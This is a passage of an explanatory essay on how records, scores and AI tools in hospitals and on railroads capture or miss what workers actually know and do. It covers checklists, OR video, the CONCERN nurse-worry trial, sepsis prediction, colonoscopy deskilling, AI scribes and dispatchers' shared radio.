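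In the English intensive care units, compliance records did not reliably show how staff worked. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that only eight of the 17 participating units understood that staff should go through the checklist during the insertion, and only two consistently did so. Elsewhere, staff could treat it as an audit form to complete afterward. Such a form may look identical to one that a nurse used to stop a doctor mid-mistake, so a full record was not proof that anybody had checked. The observers also saw good handwashing and routine use of chlorhexidine in almost all the units, including some that hardly used the checklist, so a poor record did not mean that care was poor.

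An AI monitor that read only such records would easily go wrong. In Ontario, it would find almost perfect compliance and flag nothing. If it also had the death rates, it might report that checklists do not work, when perhaps many teams had completed them without paying much attention. The monitor could not tell from the records which explanation was right, and the difference matters because a hospital should drop a useless checklist but teach its staff to use a neglected one.

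A monitor at the Dutch hospital would probably overestimate the checklist's benefit. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients whose teams completed every item, no lower for those with partly completed lists, and 57% higher for those with none. Urbach and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to selection bias. For example, a team racing to save a bleeding patient is more likely to skip the checklist, and that patient is also more likely to die. A monitor that pressed teams to complete the form in such cases could even cause a delay like the ones in Pittsburgh.

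### Video in the operating room

Some hospitals can now check the record against what happened. The OR Black Box, modeled on aircraft flight recorders, captures video, sound, the patient's vital signs and equipment data on the same timeline. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, used it in gynecological surgery to compare checklist adherence on video with adherence in the electronic medical record. This kind of comparison can show that a team ticked off a pause that never took place, or that it went through the list properly but forgot to record it.

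The recordings capture much more than checklist use. *The OR black box in urology* (2026) cites first-year data from one such system, which showed a median of 20 errors per operation and measurable differences in skill between trainees and senior surgeons. AI could make these measurements automatically and advise surgeons during the operation. The paper also cites a 2025 review that found benefits for patient safety, teamwork and skill assessment. According to *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room* (2026), hospitals that adopted the technology early report fewer errors, disruptions and distractions.

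Those are improvements in what teams do, so they are a better proxy for patient safety than a ticked box, but still a proxy. If a typical operation contains 20 errors, most of them cannot be causing serious injury, and the count could fall a good deal without any patient doing better. Showing that the recordings benefit patients would require comparing deaths or complications with and without them. Given the Ontario results, hospitals have good reason to ask for that comparison before assuming that better scores mean safer surgery.

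*The OR black box in urology* reports that surgical teams almost unanimously endorsed one use of the recordings, structured debriefings in which they discuss an operation afterward. Staff may approve of these discussions without approving of constant filming. *Operating Room Black Box (ORBB)* (2025), a study of nurses' views, describes the technology as providing a documented account of human errors, and a nurse may well want to know who will read it. According to the French survey of recording in operating rooms, hospitals learn little from errors during surgery because of a culture of secrecy, and staff underuse the existing reporting tools.

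The system removes identifying details from the video and sound to protect staff (*Balancing Ethics and Innovation*, 2025). That may not be enough to win their trust. In England, the organizers promised intensive care staff that infection data was only for learning, but some still suspected that managers would use it to judge or shame them. In a small department, colleagues might also recognize an operation without seeing a face.

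Even good video would miss some of what mattered in Michigan. When no nurse interrupts a doctor, a camera could record the same silence whether the doctor did everything correctly or the nurse was afraid to speak. A log of nurses' calls to the program's leaders would have been empty, even though the possibility of a call had stopped some doctors from cutting corners.

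## Nurses' worry and hospital warning scores

The nurses in Michigan could see when a doctor broke one of the listed rules for sterile technique. Nurses on ordinary wards often know, without any list to go by, that a patient is getting worse even though his vital signs are still normal. Researchers have measured how often they are right, and one team has built software that relies on their judgment without asking them to state it.

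### How well worry predicts deterioration

Many hospitals watch for deterioration with an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure. Vital signs tend to change late. Nurses may notice earlier that a patient is getting paler and needing a little more oxygen, or that his blood pressure takes longer to recover after they turn him in bed (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*). Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed the research and found 37 signs behind nurses' worry, grouped into ten indicators. Nurses often described worrying before the vital signs changed, but the studies were retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may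 remember more worry than she felt.

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, avoided this problem by recording nurses' worry first. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and again if it changed. This rating is similar to the drop-down menu in the invented example of the night-shift nurse. Over 31,159 patient-shifts, the nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations, and reviewers who did not know the ratings confirmed 380 of them (77%). The reviewers confirmed 79% of those identified by nurses with more than a year of experience and 68% of those identified by newer nurses, which suggests that worrying accurately is partly a skill learned on the job.

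The ratings also predicted transfers to intensive care within 24 hours, with an AUROC of 0.92. This means that the score ranks a patient who will be transferred above one who won't 92% of the time. Chance would give an AUROC of 0.5. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that most published early warning scores do worse. The risk of a transfer was 0.15% per day for the average patient, 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a 4. Even the patients who worried nurses most usually stayed on the ward the next day, though some may have stayed because staff treated them in time.

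The transfer figures somewhat overstate the nurses' accuracy. When their worry rose, nurses called a doctor or other clinician at least 93% of the time, and such a call can itself lead to the transfer that the rating predicted. The reviewers' verdicts are better evidence because they do not depend on where the patient went. The study shows that a crude number can hold much of what a nurse knows. It does not show that a hospital could use the number in place of the conversation, because the nurses kept calling. Even after a rating of 4, clinicians came to the bedside in only 43% of cases.

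Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that Dutch researchers tested a structured list of worry signs on surgical patients and found that it worked better than vital signs alone. But every such list gives nurses another form to fill in.

### How CONCERN infers worry

CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), doesn't require nurses to fill out an extra form. Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, led the team that built it. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) explains how it works, as does an earlier design paper, *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021).

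1. A nurse becomes uneasy and changes what she does. She might check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy asks for every six. She might withhold a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is about 60 and his usual rate is about 90. She might also type an optional comment next to an oxygen reading.
2. Every hour, the software examines the last 24 hours of the patient's record. It looks at how often nurses made entries and whether they made them at unusual times, such as a blood pressure check in the middle of the night. It also uses the content of their notes. For vital signs, the 2021 version counted the measurements and ignored whether the values were high or low.
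3. A machine learning model turns the pattern into a risk of deterioration within the next 24 hours. It learned from 217,166 earlier hospital stays which patterns tended to come before events such as cardiac arrest, death or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
4. The result appears as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can click on it to see which patterns produced the color.
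5. The staff decide what to do. The icon does not interrupt them, and the hospital's rules for calling help stay the same.

Rossetti and colleagues write that "the nurse is already aware that the patient is at risk." The software passes her concern on to colleagues who might never open her comments. The chart records only the traces that her judgment left in her work, not what she saw, so the software does not make her tacit knowledge explicit.

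The team says that CONCERN gives 42 hours more warning than two standard scores based on vital signs. A red CONCERN icon was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high standard score was about an event 6 hours later, so the figure doesn't mean that every patient gets 42 more hours of warning.

### The trial

Earlier warnings help only if someone acts on them, so the trial measured patient outcomes. Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. Staff in half the units saw the icon for a year, and staff in the other half did not. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

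| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | about 9% shorter |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 22% to 47%. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, estimated that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. The trial report gives an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but the averages and rate ratio it reports work out to about 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

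Unplanned transfers rose, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (2021), had listed them among the bad outcomes that the system should reduce. Rossetti and colleagues now argue that patients went to intensive care sooner, while treatment could still save them. The fall in deaths makes this plausible, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the results. Proxy measures like this can mislead. A manager who judged the wards by unplanned transfers would have switched CONCERN off even though deaths had fallen.

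Two features of the analysis could exaggerate the benefit. First, it counted a death only if the patient had not already had another of the study's events, such as an unplanned transfer. A patient who was moved to intensive care and died there would not be among the 181 deaths counted in the CONCERN group. At the usual-care rates, that group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had roughly 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths. Even if all 58 extra patients had died, they would explain less than half of the difference in deaths.

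The effect of the second feature is harder to estimate. The trial excluded patients who received a do-not-resuscitate or comfort-care-only order before any of the events. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have left more dying patients out of its count on the CONCERN wards. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, patients moved between units, and all the hospitals belonged to two urban health systems. The result is a good reason to try CONCERN elsewhere, but other hospitals should not count on a one-third drop in deaths.

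### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 meant to warn of sepsis before it developed. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. Scores there often reached the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured blood lactate, which doctors check when they suspect sepsis.

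Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much this timing mattered. Across 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, the AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they used only the scores from before a patient met the formal definition of sepsis. When they then removed every score that came after staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), it was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from chance.

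Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its score rises at 2:20. At 5:00, new test results show that the patient meets the definition of sepsis. A conventional evaluation counts this as a warning 2 hours and 40 minutes early, although it came 20 minutes after the doctor had acted. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. It was a serious problem in Michigan, where in 85% of sepsis cases staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition.

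Label leakage accounts for only part of the drop. Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, though the Epic model's fell further. Before staff had acted, the Epic model flagged only one in five patients who went on to develop sepsis, and 95% of its alerts were false. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in two county emergency departments, where the median warning time was zero minutes.

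In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 counting only scores from before clinicians acted. For the patients the model caught, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. So the new model usually gives staff information that their orders do not already show. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the original.

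The new version still produces many false alarms. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops in the next 12 hours. The usual way of measuring accuracy can hide this burden because it counts only each patient's highest score before sepsis. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) got an AUROC of 0.86 that way but only 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites. Neither study tested whether the model saves lives.

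CONCERN also infers risk from what staff do, but this is an advantage because its alerts pass a nurse's suspicions on to doctors. The original Epic model's alerts often repeated what doctors had just shown they knew. When staff knowledge leaks into a score, the resulting alert can still be valuable to someone who doesn't have that knowledge. Accuracy figures cannot distinguish these cases, so hospitals should ask who will see the alert and what that person already knows.

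The second Epic model may be more like CONCERN than it seems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) lists nurses' assessments and the drugs they give among the model's inputs. Wong's team dated clinicians' suspicion from their first order. If a nurse had been worried for an hour before anyone ordered a test, the model could have detected signs of her worry and been counted as identifying the patient first.

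### If all nurses charted alike

A score that infers worry from extra work needs nurses to be free to do more for some patients than for others. On a ward that requires vital signs every six hours, a nurse who checks a worrying patient every two hours makes 12 sets of entries a day for that patient and 4 for each of the others. If the hospital then made two-hourly checks compulsory, every patient would have 12. CONCERN would lose one of its best signs of worry, even though the hospital's compliance records would improve.

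This is an inference from how the software works, and no trial has shown it. Automatic charting could have the same effect. If monitors send readings straight to the record, the number of readings no longer indicates how worried the nurse is, and AI note-taking that writes a full comment for every patient could hide the few she would have chosen to write. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge in their design paper that automatic readings will reduce manual entries, but they predict that nurses will add more comments to highlight what matters. Some clinicians who tried an early version also pointed out that nurses often enter data later in batches, so the record can lag behind their worry.

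Nurses might also change their charting because they know how it affects the score. A nurse who wants a doctor to come could take extra readings to turn the icon red, and one who fears criticism could record extra checks for every patient. Rossetti and her team foresaw that charting might shift and planned to update the model every three months, but they found no need to at an interim check at the first site and used the same version throughout. This is reassuring about a year of use in a research project, but less so about what would happen if managers used the same data to judge nurses. The software also sends a warning when the volume of data differs from past levels. That would catch a broken connection, but not a ward where nurses record as much as ever and the extra entries no longer mean anything.

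### Disputes over alerts and monitoring

Nurses complained about warning scores before AI was involved. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* describes focus groups at six Danish hospitals in 2019. The nurses found the scores meaningful and said the scores helped nurses and doctors work together. But they were frustrated by the lack of flexibility and afraid of making mistakes when they modified a score to fit a patient.

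*AI Comes for Nursing*, an AI Now Institute report (Wells and Park, 2026), describes a nurse who is about to check on one patient when a remote "virtual nurse" sends her to another who might fall. The nurse is a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences, so the story illustrates the complaint but doesn't show how common it is. In November 2026, nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won limits on AI in their new contract, which the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette called a first (*Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars*, 2026). Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, 2026).

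Hospitals have good reasons to want alerts. International guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis, and some research links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Some institutions also present AI as a way to give nurses more influence. Rossetti said in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's announcement of the CONCERN results, that the system "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions" of nurses. A hospital that accepts this has a practical reason to protect nurses' discretion.

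Other systems monitor the nurses themselves. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported that their behavior was tracked. The sharpest dispute is at Kaiser Permanente in California, where nurses who advise patients by phone objected during contract talks to AI monitoring of call times (Twenter, 2026, *Kaiser nurses push back on AI monitoring of call times*). Seven current and former nurses said that management routinely criticizes those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call (KVIA, 2026, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse*).

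These accounts come from a few nurses in the middle of a labor dispute, and they do not show that patients were harmed. Still, call time is a poor measure of good care, because a call can run long through inefficiency or because the nurse has heard something that worries her and keeps asking questions. CONCERN uses that kind of extra attention as a sign that the patient may be in danger, but a 15-minute limit gives the nurse a reason to end the call.

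## Colonoscopy with AI, and what happened when it was switched off

CONCERN depends on nurses who keep looking closely at their patients. In colonoscopy, software now does some of the looking, and doctors may get worse at it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how this can happen in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate the routine work and keep a human operator to watch the machine and take over if it fails. The operator then gets little practice and his skill fades, but the failures he has to handle are harder than the routine work.

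Watching the machine is difficult too. Bainbridge cited research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. A classic remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also reported a concern that the first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, and their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

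Colonoscopy is a good place to test these ideas, because a doctor can use the software one day and work without it the next.

### Detection rates in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the large intestine and looks for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. AI software analyzes the video live and marks anything that looks like a polyp, usually with a box on the screen. The doctor then decides whether each marked spot is a polyp.

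The standard measure of how well endoscopists look is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It is a fairly good proxy. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 Polish screening patients for a median of ten years. Among doctors who started with a rate below 26%, the patients of those who improved later developed fewer cancers (31.8 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 40.7 for patients of those who did not). That is about nine fewer cancers among 10,000 patients over ten years. Among doctors who started above 26%, improvement made no measurable difference.

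Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021. As part of a trial, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before its arrival and the three months after. They left out each center's first 100 colonoscopies with the new system, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practiced for an average of 27.6 years.

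Before the centers introduced AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterward, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. The detection rate fell at all four centers and rose for only four endoscopists.

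The fall took these doctors from above Pilonis's 26% threshold to below it, but the threshold may not apply to their patients, because Pilonis and colleagues studied screening and these patients had come for other reasons. Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the doctors found as many of them per colonoscopy as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), though there were too few to rule out a moderate decline.

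### Workload, patients or skill

The study had no comparison center without AI, and other things also changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might just have changed their habits.

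Budzyń and colleagues had acknowledged the workload problem, but they could not check whether doctors were hurrying because they had no data on how long each inspection took. They were better able to account for differences between the patients. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, which should if anything have raised the detection rate. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower it, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result.

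The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The five women account for about two-thirds of the 39 missing patients. Their starting rates were unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back toward the average even if nothing has changed. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centers that started with the highest rates, which also fell the most.

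Another reason for doubt is that even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 randomized trials, estimates that the system used in Poland raises detection by 26% in relative terms, which would bring 28.4% up to about 36%. So something probably lowered detection whether or not the AI was running. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could do that. Deskilling could too, if doctors had begun to search less thoroughly in general, because the software can only mark what the camera shows it.

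Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, that the size and consistency of the drop pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Budzyń and colleagues suggest in their paper that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was helping them. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more benign reading: doctors who can rely on the software to spot polyps may give more attention to other things, such as exposing parts of the intestine that are hard to see. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, for instance by never having doctors practice without AI. Replying to this and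 other letters, Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious than in the interview, calling their study "hypothesis-generating" and asking for trials to determine whether the effect was real.

### What AI adds while it is on

Any loss of skill has to be weighed against the software's benefits. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, but they question that figure. In a typical trial, the same doctors work both with and without AI, so if using it makes them worse on their own, the comparison group will do badly and the software will look better than it is.

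A large American study avoids this problem. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly selected Veterans Health Administration facilities that received AI with 97 that were still waiting for it. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The first group's starting rate was measured before its doctors had used the devices, so deskilling cannot have inflated the gain. A literal reading of the Polish figures implies that AI makes doctors find less even when it is on. If that were true in ordinary practice, the detection rate at the facilities with AI should have fallen.

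The American result gives little evidence of how the doctors would do without AI, because most of them rarely worked without it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a survey of 124 endoscopists. About three-quarters said they used AI in more than 80% of screening and surveillance colonoscopies, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. Dominitz compared the devices to backup cameras in cars, which may make drivers worse at reversing without one but also prevent accidents.

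It is also uncertain how much the extra adenomas matter. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* describes a randomized trial at centers that already had high detection rates. Most of the additional adenomas in the trial were tiny, and doctors found about as many advanced ones with AI as without it. No randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

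### Taking the AI away in Norway

The closest thing to a replication so far is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, published in June 2026 by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The 2026 study followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

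| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was switched off, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The less experienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate, but the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed few colonoscopies in the final phase, which raised the group's average. The difference almost vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy.

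The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its results may differ from the Polish study's because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Norwegian study's final phase also took months, so a brief slump just after they stopped would be hard to see in the average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI. It did not improve their results, and the researchers suspect that some of them disliked using it.

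A Japanese study is closer to the Polish setup, since its doctors used AI in some rooms and worked without it in others. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one hospital. But doctors can improve a lot in three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some deskilling. In February 2026, the same group wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to support a firm conclusion.

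If the Polish drop was real, it looks more like a lapse in attention than lost knowledge. A doctor who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like would need to relearn it, and three months is a short time to forget. A doctor who has got used to waiting for a box on the screen may recover within weeks of losing the software. Either problem would still lead to missed adenomas during a software outage. None of the three studies followed doctors who had trained with AI from the beginning, the equivalent of Bainbridge's second generation of operators.

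### AI scribes

Many doctors now also use AI scribes, which record their conversations with patients and draft clinical notes for them to check and sign. Doctors have welcomed these scribes because paperwork takes up much of their day and contributes to burnout.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual for two months. Physicians given Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which was not statistically significant. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the time saved per recorded visit may be larger. Burnout and workload scores improved modestly with both scribes. These were secondary outcomes, and the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may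 reflect their enthusiasm for it.

Other trials had similar results. In one, described in UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, 66 practitioners started using a scribe in three waves, and their burnout scores fell. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* summarizes another, in which doctors tried two scribes in turn and had less burnout and shorter note times. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty. The time saved may not be the main benefit. Rebecca Mishuris, Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, said in its *ai scribes linked to modest reductions in ehr documentation time* that the savings her team observed were too small to fully explain the drop in burnout.

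Physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues said that the scribes' drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the researchers recorded one mild adverse event. Doctors probably missed other errors, because checking twenty mostly accurate drafts a day is the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

Scribes could also affect how doctors think. Composing a note makes a doctor decide which of the patient's complaints matter and whether the findings fit the diagnosis, and a doctor who only edits a draft may skip that step. But many notes are routine, and a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient. The trials by Lukac's team and at UW Health measured time, well-being and the quality of the notes, not clinical reasoning. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the scribes' long-term effects on thinking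 as a subject for further research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skills after using any kind of AI and found only the Polish colonoscopy study. Researchers could test scribes similarly, by taking them away from doctors who have used them for a year and comparing those doctors' diagnoses with those of colleagues who never had one.

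## Replacing railway dispatchers' shared radio with digital messages

Some of the knowledge that keeps people safe on a railroad comes from overhearing each other, whereas the skill at risk in colonoscopy belongs to one doctor looking at a screen. Railroad dispatchers in a control center decide which trains may use which stretch of track, and they close track while crews repair it. They talk to train crews and track workers by radio, and because everyone shares the channel, anyone in range can hear messages meant for someone else. This is known as the party line, after the telephone lines that several households once shared.

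In the 1990s, the US Federal Railroad Administration began studying data link, a replacement for shared radio that sends digital messages to the screens of chosen recipients. Software can check the record these messages leave, but nobody else can overhear them. The agency therefore sponsored research into what dispatchers learned by listening to the radio.

### What dispatchers overhear

Roth, Malsch and Multer (2001), in *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains*, describe two control centers where they watched and interviewed dispatchers in 1998. A dispatcher's screen showed which block of track a train was in, but a block could be 5 to 20 miles long, and the train might be standing still. Dispatchers learned some of what the screen left out by listening to the shared radio. When a train was ready to leave a station, the conductor would tell the engineer, who drives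 the train, something like "OK out of New London". If the timetable said 10:15 and the dispatcher heard this at 10:24, he knew the train was nine minutes late and could start changing his plans for the trains it was due to meet.

Another dispatcher heard an engineer call the mechanical department about a failing locomotive on a train with 500 or 600 passengers. The dispatcher began working out his options early and held back another train to limit the delay.

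In the most striking case, a dispatcher heard a flagman, who protects a track crew from trains, tell his crew that it was OK to come out of a lot at Endels. The flagman had asked the dispatcher to close one track, but the dispatcher knew that Endels was on the far side of another, which was still open to trains. He immediately set the signals to stop and called the flagman.

One dispatcher said that you "fine tune your ear" to pick out what matters. That takes practice and knowledge of the territory, since the remark about Endels would have sounded harmless to someone who didn't know where the tracks ran. Roth, Malsch and colleagues note in *Understanding How Railroad Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* that researchers have found similar benefits from shared channels in air traffic control and space shuttle mission control.

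### Unwritten courtesies

Track workers and train crews listen too. *Teamwork in Railroad Operations and Implications for New Technology* (Roth, Rosenhand and Multer, 2020) combines the dispatcher research with later studies of track workers, engineers and freight conductors. Engineers call out signals over the radio as they approach them, and the person in charge of a track crew uses these calls to work out which trains are nearby. Workers who have their backs to a train or are running noisy equipment may not notice it coming.

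People also pass on information that no rule requires them to share. Dispatchers warn track workers about a train coming at an unusual time or from an unexpected direction. Train crews tell other trains about trespassers. Track workers who ride past a crew may later call to tell it that a train is heading its way. In one case, a dispatcher told an engineer to expect a stop signal because another train had halted ahead. The dispatcher called this message a "courtesy". The signal alone should have been enough, but without the warning the engineer would not have been expecting it and might have missed it or wondered whether it was faulty.

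Railroads did not teach these habits in formal training. Workers generally did not mention them in interviews, so the researchers learned of them mainly by watching people work. Much of this knowledge is relational in Collins's sense. Roth and colleagues could not say how the habits began or how new workers pick them up, and they warn that a railroad could discourage the habits by accident.

The field studies make a good case that overhearing can prevent accidents, and the flagman's story is hard to dismiss. But the studies did not count how often overhearing prevents accidents, or compare accident rates on railroads with and without a party line.

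### Keeping the function without the radio

The radio also caused problems. One dispatcher estimated that he handled 178 communications in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.7 minutes. Another recalled that nine operators along the line had screened his calls until the railroad eliminated their jobs and every call came to him. Much of the talk was irrelevant to dispatchers, and interference made some of it hard to understand. Callers who got no answer often kept calling, which made the congestion worse.

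An open channel can also discourage people from speaking frankly. A dispatcher told Roth and colleagues that track workers found it embarrassing to admit over the radio that they weren't sure where they were. They could discuss it at length by phone. So the shared radio could help dispatchers catch mistakes but also make workers less willing to ask for help.

The researchers concluded that a new system must preserve the safety-critical information that people get from the party line, but not necessarily the radio itself. They thought dispatchers eavesdropped partly because they had so little other information. In their 2020 report, Roth and colleagues suggest sending digital messages to groups and giving dispatchers, train crews and track workers a shared map of everyone's location. Portable devices could also warn workers who are about to leave the protected area.

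For train delays, this should work better than the radio, since a map with live positions is more precise than a remark about New London. It is less clear that it would have helped the flagman in time. He did not know he was making a mistake, so he had no reason to message the dispatcher about it. The sender of a group message has to decide in advance who needs to know, whereas on an open channel a listener can notice something whose importance the speaker has missed. A location alarm might have caught the flagman's error, but perhaps only as his crew reached the live track, while the dispatcher acted when he heard the plan.

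### Radio and digital messages in a simulator

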